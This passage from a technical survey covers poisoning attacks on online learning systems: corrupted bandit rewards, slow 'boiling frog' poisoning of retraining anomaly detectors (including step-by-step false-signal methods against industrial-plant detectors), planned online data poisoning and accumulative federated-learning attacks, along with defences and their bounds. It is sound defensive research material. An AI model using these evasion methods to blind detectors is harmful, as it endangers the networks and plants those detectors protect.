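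The term $dC$ is unavoidable if the attacker sees the action before corrupting the reward, as in the model of *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), where the attacker also knows the true weights and the noise. If the attacker must choose the corruption before seeing the action, the best possible term is $\sqrt d\,C$. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) worked out this difference and began the study of a harder problem, in which the true weights change adversarially from round to round and the attacker also corrupts the rewards.

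The newest result solves most of that harder problem. Algorithms for hostile rewards usually multiply the rewards of rarely chosen actions by a large factor, as EXP3 does. An attacker who sees the action can therefore wait for one that the learner picks only one time in a hundred, and each unit of tampering then counts a hundred times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) replaces these multipliers with a separate limit for each action on how far one reward can move the estimates. The resulting regret is of order $d\sqrt T + dC$, the same as when the weights stay fixed, while the 2024 bound had $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ as its first term. With a finite list of $k$ actions, the first term is $\sqrt{dT\log k}$. The learner must know $C$ and $T$. For a continuous range of actions, it must use a list that grows exponentially with $d$,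 and nobody has found an efficient algorithm with the same rate.

Other results extend the theory to nonlinear rewards and heavy-tailed noise. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows very general models of the reward, but it assumes the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt in advance, and its regret grows like $\sqrt{TC}$. For 1,000 corrupted rounds in a million, that is about 32,000 before other factors, whereas an additive bound would add a multiple of 1,000. Most work on changing action sets assumes that extreme rewards are very rare. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) handles both corruption and heavy-tailed noise.

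An attacker can do more damage with the same budget when rewards are yes-or-no, such as clicks. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that expected regret can be at least $\frac{9}{512}\kappa C$, where $C$ is the attacker's budget, $\kappa = 1/[p(1-p)]$, and $p$ is the chance of a success in the hard problem it constructs. The attacker uses budget only when it erases a success, so if successes are rare, a small budget is enough to hide them for a long time. At $p = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 1.8 times the budget, and it nearly doubles each time $p$ halves.

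### A defence that tunes itself

Many defences require someone to choose a setting, such as how much corruption to allow for. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) lets the defence learn its setting while the attacker also learns. The learner has to find a policy for a Markov decision process, where actions change the state. Each round has four steps.

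1. The environment produces a true reward function, which may be hostile.
2. The attacker picks an attack setting and alters the reward function, hoping that the learner will adopt a particular bad policy.
3. The defender sees the altered function, picks one of $D$ defence settings and computes a policy.
4. The defender learns the policy's true score, between 0 and 1. The attacker sees the policy, the setting and the probabilities behind it.

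The Exp3-DARP algorithm treats the $D$ settings as arms and uses EXP3 to choose among them. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$, which is about 480 for ten settings and 10,000 rounds. Even a defender who saw the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round could not keep regret below order $\sqrt T$.

This bound does not depend on $C$, even though the attacker's budget is unlimited, because the attacker cannot falsify the score that trains the defence. An attacker who could also falsify that score would be in the same position as the attacker who steers EXP3. The defender must also know the form of the attack. Nika and colleagues prove that weaker defences, which ignore the attack's structure or the altered rewards, can fall behind the best fixed setting by an amount proportional to $T$.

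That best fixed setting is a weak benchmark, since all $D$ settings may perform badly. The bound is also for ordinary regret rather than policy regret, so it doesn't account for how this attacker would have reacted to a different defence.

When the true rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm has lower regret, ranging from order $\log T$ to order $T^{1/3}$ depending on how smoothly the attacker changes its strategy. In three synthetic environments, both algorithms clearly outperformed an agent that ignored attacks and one that used a fixed defence.

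### When corruption grows with the game

An attacker who can falsify a fixed share of the feedback has a budget $C$ that grows in proportion to $T$. If it changes 1 per cent of rewards by a full unit, $C$ is 10,000 after a million rounds and ten million after a billion. No algorithm can then guarantee that the loss per round will shrink to zero, because Gupta and colleagues' lower limit of order $C$ applies to every budget up to $T/2$. If the attacker sees the chosen arm, the limit is $k$ times higher, and with many arms even a small share of false rewards can make the learner lose most of what it could have earned.

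The learner may still be able to limit the harm. Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who can act in each round with a fixed probability $\eta$, independently of other rounds. This is like shifting every arm's mean by up to $\eta$, so the learner can still rule out arms that are more than $2\eta$ worse than the best. Its regret is of order $\eta T + S$.

In one setting, corruption can grow with $T$ while regret stays close to logarithmic. Zimmert and Seldin describe an earlier algorithm, EXP3++, that achieves this if, at every time $t$, the attacker has altered at most $t\Delta/4$ observations of any arm, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. Lykouris and colleagues add that the attacker must choose these observations without reacting to the learner. With a gap of 0.3, the attacker could alter at most 7.5 per cent of an arm's observations in the long run, and none in the first thirteen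 rounds, when tampering does the most damage.

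## How does slow poisoning get past a detector that keeps relearning what is normal?

An attacker who supplies a fixed share of a bandit algorithm's feedback can do harm for as long as the algorithm runs, and an *anomaly detector* is open to the same kind of attack. The detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ too much, so it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But normal behaviour changes, so many detectors keep retraining on recent data. An attacker can repeatedly send slightly unusual data until the detector accepts something it would once have flagged.

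### Dragging the centre

A *centroid detector* represents each item, such as a web request, as a point in space. It averages the points it has learned from to find a centre, and raises an alarm when a new point is further than a radius $r$ from that centre. Engineers have used such detectors on network traffic, wireless sensors and jet engine vibrations.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how fast an attacker can move the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a point that lies outside the radius. The attacker can add data but can't change or delete any, and knows the detector's exact state. This knowledge is plausible because someone who watches the same traffic can train a similar detector. The journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012), spells out the assumptions that the detector starts from clean data, keeps its radius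 fixed, and learns only from points it accepts.

A fake point beyond the radius is therefore wasted. The best fake lies exactly at the edge, one radius from the current centre, in the direction of the point the attacker wants accepted. When the centre moves, the edge moves with it, and the attacker places the next fake a little further out.

Let $D_i$ be the distance the centre has moved after $i$ fakes, measured in radii. If the detector began with $n$ points and keeps everything, each new fake is one point among more and more, so its effect shrinks:

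$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of $n$ points, every fake moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius, however many came before:

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph obtained the reassuring result for unlimited memory in 2006, but the result for a fixed window is much less so. The table shows how many fakes the attacker needs when $n = 1{,}000$ and all new data come from the attacker.

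| Shift of the centre, in radii | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory is a strong defence only when the attacker has to shift the detector a long way, and it makes almost no difference when the required shift is a tenth of the detector's radius.

The formula $i/n$ applies to a detector that makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average. Removing a random stored point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point also moves the centre steadily, but in the long run about twice as fast, or two radii for every $n$ fakes. This is because the points in the window are on average half a window old, and each was one radius ahead of the centre when it arrived. Since the centre is the average of these points, it must move one radius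 for every $n/2$ fakes.

A detector could also discard the stored point nearest to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied. The attacker can still calculate which fake would push out a stored point far behind it and so move the centre the most, although Kloft and Laskov expected this rule to make the attack harder. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre again moved at a steady rate. The attack got faster as the number of dimensions grew, and with many dimensions it was faster than $i/n$.

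### Honest traffic pulls back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose it supplies only a share $v$, and the rest is honest traffic centred where the detector started. When the centre has moved by $D$, a fake pushes it forward by $1/n$ and an honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. These effects balance when $v = (1-v)D$, so on average the centre never gets further than

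$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov's limit is an early *certificate*, a proof that no attack within stated bounds can do more than a given amount of harm. Researchers have since found certificates for classifiers too.

The window length $n$ affects how soon the attacker reaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a 5 per cent share, the centre covers half the distance in about 730 points of mixed traffic.

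This result assumes that honest points come independently from one fixed distribution and lie within one radius of the original centre. It also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all of them, even those that fall outside the radius once the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call that last assumption artificial. A real detector would reject honest points outside the radius, which pull the centre back hardest.

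A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose honest points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the detector's radius is 1. When the centre has moved by $D$, the detector rejects a share $D/2$ of the honest points, and the average pull of honest traffic falls from $D$ to $D(2-D)/4$. For an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic, the ceiling on $D$ roughly doubles, to 0.11 radii. The pull never exceeds 1/4, so an attacker with more than 20 per cent can drag the centre away without limit.

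The rejected honest points are also a warning, because each of them raises a false alarm. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. Assuming also that honest traffic is symmetric around its centre, they prove that the centre moves on average by at most

$$\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

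| Attacker's share of traffic | Ceiling if the detector learns from all honest points | Ceiling with false alarms limited to 0.5% | Ceiling with false alarms limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.316 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.105 |

A strict limit on false alarms therefore restores nearly all of the guarantee without the artificial assumption. It sometimes does better than the bound. In the one-dimensional example, the false-alarm rate reaches 0.5 per cent when the centre has moved by only 0.01 radii, and learning stops at that point.

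### Real web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 honest web requests recorded at a German research institute, and on 20 kinds of exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They adjusted the exploits to resemble honest requests except in the malicious part. Their detector compared requests by their three-byte sequences. An attacker could hide the fake content in the body of a type of request that doesn't need one, since web servers are supposed to ignore that body.

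When the attacker controlled all new data, it had to replace at most 35 per cent of the 250 stored requests. These exploits lay close to normal traffic, with typical distances of 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge in a detector trained on 1,000 requests. Unlimited memory would have been little help over such short distances, but the limit on how far an attacker can shift the detector with only a share of the traffic was useful. By that formula, the attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of all traffic, depending on the exploit. On a busy website, having to send that much traffic could make the attack not worthwhile.

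For the exploit furthest out, the predicted share was 15.2 per cent. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent. The match is impressive, but the test drew its honest requests from one unchanging collection, as the theory assumes.

### Boiling frogs

Security researchers call this a *boiling frog* attack, after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tried it in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using five-minute traffic volumes for 54 links in Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs.

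The detector used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Four such directions captured most of the normal traffic. The detector raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic fell outside those four directions.

The attacker had taken over one hub and sent irregular bursts of junk traffic along a route it planned to flood later. PCA then treated variation on that route as normal, so less of the later flood was left unexplained.

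| Junk traffic added | Chance that the detector misses the flood |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | about 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Rising by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |

Three weekly rises of 5 per cent compound to about 16 per cent, so the slow attack did not use less traffic than the one-week attacks in this table. Its advantage is that each week looks much like the one before. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) compares the two approaches directly and reports that the slow attack needs significantly less junk traffic and takes only moderately longer.

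Giving the detector more directions did not protect it. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence, ANTIDOTE, based on robust statistics. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squared deviations, so a few large bursts can change the directions it finds. ANTIDOTE uses a measure of spread based on medians, which occasional bursts hardly affect. The defence made poisoning much less effective, but it came with no upper limit on the attack's effect like the one for the centroid detector.

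Slow poisoning can also make a filter harm the people it is meant to protect. Some file-sharing programs give every computer a position on a virtual map, so that the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Each computer adjusts its own position using the positions and delays that others report. To block false reports, researchers had added a filter that ignores reports far outside the usual range.

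In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past this filter by changing the false positions in small steps. They tested the attack on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. Without attackers, the typical error in predicted delays was 11 per cent. When attackers made up 5 per cent of the network, it rose to 28 per cent after two hours and 57 per cent after 14 hours. An older attack, in which 11 per cent of the computers reported random positions, had caused errors of at most about 23 per cent, even without a filter.

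In the centroid model, honest data keep pulling the centre back. On the virtual map, the attackers' false reports got through the filter and pushed selected victims towards a distant location, while the other computers pulled them back. But once a victim had moved far enough, the filters on the other computers classed it as an outlier and ignored its reports.

### Industrial plants

Detectors built on neural networks might be harder to shift, because no single average determines what they accept. Plant operators can use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a series of sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) concluded that autoencoders that keep retraining are robust to poisoning, but later experiments weakened that conclusion considerably.

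*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies an attacker who controls one sensor and has full knowledge of the detector. The attacker might want to report a low water level when the tank is full, so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. The plant's controller and the detector both see the same false reading, and the detector retrains only on data that raise no alarm.

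The simpler of their two methods works much like the attack on a centroid.

1. Take the last false signal that the detector accepted, and move it part of the way towards the signal planned for the real attack.
2. If this raises an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. If it doesn't, let the detector train on the new signal and continue from there.
4. Stop when the planned attack no longer raises an alarm.

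The other method retraces the detector's training backwards to calculate how each false reading affects the final network.

Kravchik and colleagues used data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The table shows how many false signals the simpler method needed, depending on how many consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together. "Failed" means the method found no solution within 300 attempts.

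| What the attacker wants to report | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 rising by 1 mm a second* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tank 1 high | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Tank 1 dangerously low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Tank 3 dangerously high, first case | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Tank 3 dangerously high, second case | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tank 3 falling by 1 mm a second* | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
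| Tank 4 low* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

(In the rows with an asterisk, the detector used an alarm threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.2.)

The attacker could hide six of the seven attacks even from detectors that looked at 30 readings together. The exception, a slowly falling level in tank 3, had taken only one or two false signals to hide at the usual threshold. The protection therefore came more from the settings than from the neural network. A threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this plant's data.

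In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) went on to poison a detector for a simulated chemical plant. Unlike recorded data, a working plant changes in response to false readings, because its controllers act on them. This may trigger other alarms or shut the plant down too early. The attacker therefore trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict a shutdown.

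In one attack, false readings exaggerated the flow out of a tank for almost three hours. The controllers closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened again and the liquid flooded the next tank, which shut down the plant. Without poisoning, the detector raised an alarm early in the attack. After five false signals had poisoned it, it raised one only just before the shutdown, too late to help. In the other three scenarios, four to eleven false signals stopped the detector from raising any alarm.

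An attacker who knows less about the detector has more trouble. In the same study, researchers calculated false signals against an autoencoder and tested them on a detector with a different kind of neural network. The false signals reduced the second detector's error by a similar amount, but the planned attack remained visible in all 70 combinations of settings.

Running two autoencoders side by side also made attacks harder to hide. In a test on artificial signals, an attacker needed eight false signals to hide an attack from an autoencoder that looked at two readings together, and five to hide it from one that looked at 22. When either autoencoder could raise the alarm, the attacker needed 62.

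### Keeping up with honest change

A centroid detector that never relearned would be the safest against poisoning, but it would soon raise alarms about ordinary traffic. Suppose honest traffic drifts by one radius every 10,000 points. With a window of $n$ points and removal of the current average, the centre lags behind honest traffic by $n/10{,}000$ radii. The table compares this lag with the effort an attacker needs.

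| Window | Lag behind honest traffic without an attack, in radii | Fakes needed to move the centre by one radius with full control | Ceiling for an attacker with 5% of traffic, without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.053 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.053 |

Making the window ten times as long slows the attacker tenfold, but it also makes the detector lag ten times as far behind honest traffic. With a window of 10,000 points, the average honest point lies on the edge, so the detector would reject much of the honest traffic and lose track of it. Unlimited memory is worse because the lag keeps growing. After 20,000 points, honest traffic has moved by two radii, while the average of all points has moved by only about one.

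Limiting the attacker's share of traffic avoids this trade-off, because the ceiling is the same for every window. For example, a website could limit how many of each visitor's requests it learns from, though an attacker with many addresses could get around that.

Kravchik and colleagues found that, given unlimited time, their methods could make the autoencoder accept almost any attack. In a real plant, though, normal drift would gradually undo the poisoning, and human operators would have more time to notice it.

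Limiting false alarms is harder when honest traffic changes. A slow attack and a rapid honest change both push honest points outside the radius, so a rise in the false-alarm rate could come from either. If the detector stops learning whenever the rate rises, it will also stop when honest traffic has changed and it most needs to adapt. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, estimating the false-alarm rate on them, and only then letting the detector learn from them. This gives a more reliable estimate, but someone still has to find out why the rate went up.

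A sudden legitimate change is an even bigger problem for a detector that learns only from the requests it accepts. If a software update moves all legitimate requests by three radii overnight, the detector will reject all of them and never adapt, while an attacker who covers the same distance in small steps will get through.

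## Does planning ahead make poisoning of a data stream more effective?

An attacker shifting a centroid detector doesn't need to plan ahead, because the best fake example to add next doesn't depend on the data still to come. But when a classifier is trained by gradient descent, one training example can change the effect of later ones. An attacker who alters examples while the model is still learning, which researchers call *online data poisoning*, might therefore gain by accepting poor results now for better ones later.

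### How one example changes the next

Write $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\ell$ for the loss. Each new example $z_t$ moves the parameters by one gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t).$$

The gradient depends on $\theta_t$, which depends on every earlier example. For logistic regression, a standard two-class classifier, an example with features $x$ and label $y = \pm 1$ adds $\eta\, y x/(1+e^{y\theta_t^\top x})$ to the parameters. With a single feature and an honest example where $x = y = 1$, the step is only $0.12\eta$ if $\theta = 2$, because the model already classifies the example confidently. If poison has pushed $\theta$ to $-2$, the same example causes a step of $0.88\eta$, about seven times as large. In this case, honest examples move $\theta$ back, and their steps are larger the further poison has pushed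 it.

In a model with more than one layer, honest data can also do harm. Suppose the model predicts $uvx$ and the right answer is about $x$, so that $uv$ should be 1. The settings $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ give identical predictions, so no test of accuracy can tell them apart. The model then takes one gradient step on half the squared error, with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$, using an honest but slightly noisy example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1.1$. The step raises $uv$ to about 1.02 from the first setting but to about 2 from the second, where $v$ doubles to 0.2.

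An attacker who could only supply examples could not move this model from the first setting to the second, because each example changes $u$ and $v$ equally when they start out equal. The move would be easy for an attacker who could rewrite the model's updates.

### Where to put the poison

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, considered an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples. In their *semi-online* setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains a classifier on a stream and then releases it. In their *fully online* setting, the attacker wants to do harm throughout the stream, for example to a tool that predicts market prices.

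If $F$ is the attacker's objective and $T$ the length of the stream, the effect of altering example $x_i$ on the final model is

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta_T)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F(\theta_T)}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{\partial \theta_T}{\partial \theta_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect, and the factors in the middle measure how much of it survives each later step. If every step cancelled 1 per cent of the remaining effect, poison added 100 rounds before the end would keep 37 per cent of its effect, and poison added 400 rounds before the end would keep 2 per cent. In that case, an attacker interested only in the final model should wait, while one interested in the models throughout the stream should act earlier so that the poison affects more of them.

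Wang and Chaudhuri tested this on streams of 400 examples from four datasets: artificial data with two features, spam emails, handwritten digits and pictures of footwear. Their greedy search repeatedly alters the most influential example, and the table shows where it put most of the poison.

| Learning rate | Only the final model counts | The whole stream counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start for artificial data and spam, more spread out for digits and footwear |
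| Falling slowly, like $1/\sqrt t$ | End | Start for artificial data and spam, more spread out for digits and footwear |
| Falling fast, like $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The learner whose learning rate fell fast was the most vulnerable of the three, because the first examples caused by far the largest steps and later steps were too small to undo them.

The best attack on the whole stream was usually a different one, which can spend part of its budget on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly. The best share to spend at the start depended on the data. With a slowly falling learning rate, it was most often 75 per cent for the artificial data and spam, but zero for the two sets of images.

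### Steering a model through an unknown future

Real attackers don't know which examples will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the attack as a control problem, much as Deng and colleagues did for an opponent steering a mean-based learner. The state is the model's parameters together with the honest example that has just arrived, and the control is the altered example that the attacker passes on instead. The attacker tries to minimize a total over all rounds, with later rounds discounted. Each round adds the size of the alteration plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far the model is from the attacker's target.

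The attacker estimates from past examples what the stream is likely to contain, plans perhaps 100 rounds ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Engineers use the same method, called *model predictive control*, in cars and oil refineries. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the stream draws from a finite set of examples, the attacker's penalty for not knowing their frequencies shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations. Defenders can use the formulation too. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) uses it to tune a learner's settings against an attacker who adapts to the current model.

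In one experiment, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of data, at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. With no attack, the attacker's total cost was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimised each round's cost separately, reduced it only to 3,372. The planner reduced it to 1,265, almost matching the 1,256 of an attacker who knew the whole stream. The planner made large changes to the data at first, then smaller ones to hold the estimates in place.

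The results on ten real datasets were similar. On several, the planner's costs over the first 50 rounds were higher than if it had done nothing, but it made up for them later. It did less well when it had only enough computing time to look 20 rounds ahead.

### Two meanings of "greedy"

A later study, *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023), seems to contradict this, because its greedy attacks did almost as well as attacks by someone who knew the entire future stream. But its greedy attacker balances the penalty for the current alteration against the harm at the next step, and multiplies that harm by a weight it tunes beforehand by simulating the long run. In the study's linear model, the right weight is the number of steps the learner takes to forget, which was 50 with the settings used.

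The effect of the weight is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the clustering experiment, with one centre, squared costs and the original settings (a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda = 10$ and a discount of 0.99 per round). The honest data average −1, the centre starts at −2 and the target is −3.

| Attacker | Shift of the first example | Shift per example in the long run | Where the centre settles |
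|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, next step counted once | 0.1 | 0.18 | −1.18 |
| Planning ahead | 3.0 | 1.67 | −2.67 |
| Greedy, next step counted 50 times | 4.8 | 1.67 | −2.67 |

Altering an example moves the centre by only 1 per cent of the alteration, so an attacker who counts that benefit once alters examples very little. But 99 per cent of the movement remains one round later, and 98 per cent the round after that. The discounted total over future rounds is about 50 times the benefit counted once. The weighted attacker already applies this multiplier, so it reaches the same result as the planner without planning ahead.

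The weighted attacker and the planner differ in the early rounds, when the weighted attacker alters the data more than it needs to. Margiotta and colleagues mostly ignored those rounds because they measured costs only after the attack had settled. They also altered labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues altered features. They could compare greedy attacks to ones with full foresight only for two simple models, because the calculation was infeasible for a neural network. The evidence suggests that an attacker trying to steer a simple model to a fixed target and keep it there needs to value the future correctly but gains little from a detailed plan.

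Margiotta and colleagues also found a threshold in the strength of the attack. Let $C$ be the price of altering labels, so that a low $C$ means a strong attack, and suppose the attacker wants to reverse every label. For a linear model learning from very large batches, the parameters settle at

$$\theta = (1-2d)\,\theta_{\text{honest}}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

The parameters change smoothly with $C$, but the predicted class depends only on the sign of the model's output. At $C = 1.1$ the parameters are about 5 per cent of the values they would have without the attack and every prediction is still correct, while at $C = 0.9$ they are about −5 per cent and every prediction is wrong. With small batches, accuracy falls more gradually as $C$ decreases, but it starts to fall at a higher $C$ because the attacker can tailor its changes to each example. If the attacker can reach only a tenth of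 each large batch, $C$ has to be ten times smaller for the attack to have the same effect.

Logistic regression and three types of neural network collapsed similarly on real images. None of these learners had a defence, and monitoring accuracy alone would have given little warning.

### Saving up harm for one batch

Planning matters much more if the attacker has to stay hidden until the end. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, assumed that someone is watching the model's accuracy and will stop training if it drops. Their attacker first prepares the model over many quiet steps, then does the damage in a single one. To a first approximation, training on a batch $S$ changes the loss on test data $V$ by

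$$-\eta\,\nabla L(V;\theta)^\top\,\nabla L(S;\theta).$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the batch improves the model. During the quiet phase, the attacker moves $\theta$ towards a region where they point in opposite directions, while keeping accuracy within a set range. An ordinary batch then makes the model worse, as the noisy example did in the model with $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$.

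The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a medium-sized neural network that had trained on clean data for 20,000 steps. After 1,000 quiet steps, accuracy was 82.09 per cent. One batch of clean data then cut it to 27.66 per cent. An ordinary attack, with one poisoned batch and no preparation, lowered it only from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent. The damage grew with the number of quiet steps. In a related test, accuracy after a clean batch was 84 per cent following 50 quiet steps, 63 per cent following 200 and 42 per cent following 500.

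These figures come from a simulation of *federated learning*, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model. The attacker saw the model's parameters throughout, knew which batch would trigger the collapse, and rewrote the updates directly. If it controlled only some of the devices, it could still cancel out the other devices' updates, provided it knew what they would be.

The comparison also depends on the system's limit on the size of each update. Without that limit, one ordinary poisoned batch, scaled up enough, cut accuracy to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The quiet phase helps the attacker get around the limit by spreading the work over many small updates. A limit ten times stricter stopped the ordinary attack almost completely, but the prepared model's accuracy still fell to 70 per cent. Strict limits also slow down learning from clean data.

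An attacker who could make only slight changes to the images did far less damage. After a quiet phase of preparation, a clean batch lowered accuracy from 80.90 to 76.94 per cent. When the changes were larger and the final batch was poisoned, accuracy fell by about 11 or 12 points, compared with 3 points without preparation. Planning ahead made the poisoned batch about four times as damaging, but accuracy remained around 70 per cent rather than collapsing.

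In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed a defence that exploits the attacker's need to tailor its poison to the current model. It keeps an old copy of the model and compares the two models' outputs on each new example. Poisoned examples tend to produce a larger difference than honest ones, and the defence alters those examples to counteract the poison. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, starting from 86.3 per cent.

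| Defence | After the quiet phase | After the final batch | With clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 50.4% | 84.4% |
| Limit on update size | 79.7% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
| Correcting every example | 80.1% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Correcting suspicious examples | 81.2% | 77.3% | 84.7% |

The new defence was only about two points better than a simple limit on updates. In the undefended runs, accuracy had dropped by more than ten points before the final batch, so this attack was not stealthy. Zhu and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the comparison and kept the difference small. As that constraint tightened, the drop caused by the final batch shrank from 30 points to 5, so the attacker lost most of the effect by avoiding detection.

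### Filters on easy and hard problems

A simpler defence is to reject suspicious examples before the model learns from them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four common filters for logistic regression:

- The *norm* filter rejects examples whose features are too large overall.
- The *labelling* filter lets the attacker submit examples but has someone else label them.
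- The *centroid* filter rejects examples too far from the average of their class.
- The *slab* filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line joining the averages of the two classes.

The norm filter is always weak, because an attacker who adds poison at the end of the stream can bring the model within $\epsilon$ of any target with a number of examples that grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Each of the other three filters can make some targets unreachable, however much poison the attacker adds. For the centroid and slab filters, this requires a strict enough threshold and class averages computed from clean data that the attacker can't alter, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a filter that keeps updating its estimate of what is normal.

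Wang and colleagues tested every filter except the labelling filter, with poison making up 10 per cent of the stream. The slab filter did best and could block attacks while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of honest examples. The norm filter did worst. Filters generally worked best when they accepted 70 or 90 per cent of honest data, because stricter filters discarded too much of what the model needed to learn.

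The difficulty of the problem also mattered. Errors were lowest on a medical dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100 features, where attacks on weakly filtered learners caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explained this with two extreme cases, both using the norm filter and one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the first, the only feature is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Any honest example is enough to learn the rule, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example gives information about only one. A poisoned example can push the model slightly the wrong way on all of them at once, and the attacker can almost certainly make it misclassify at least half of the first million honest examples.

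### Models that learn one task after another

In *continual learning*, the stream arrives as a series of tasks, such as recognising ten new kinds of object at a time, and the model should learn each one without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker that could corrupt the images of one task but couldn't see the model or any other task, so it couldn't plan ahead.

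Ordinary corruptions such as blurring were enough to damage the model's performance on both earlier and later tasks. When the model trained on all the classes together, corrupting the same images did not harm performance on the other classes. In one version, the attacker corrupted only half the classes in the task, so that the model learned to tell classes apart by the corruption instead of the objects. Poison can therefore have delayed effects even if the attacker didn't calculate them.

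Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each task and measuring how much training changes the activity in its layers. If the change is larger than a clean task would cause, the system restores the saved copy and skips the task.

However, a large change can also come from an honest task that repairs the damage from a poisoned one before it. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, deal with this by combining the last two updates into a score in which the influence of all earlier tasks cancels out. If the score is too high, the model doesn't update. They prove that the model still converges to the right answer if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, even with poison of unlimited size.

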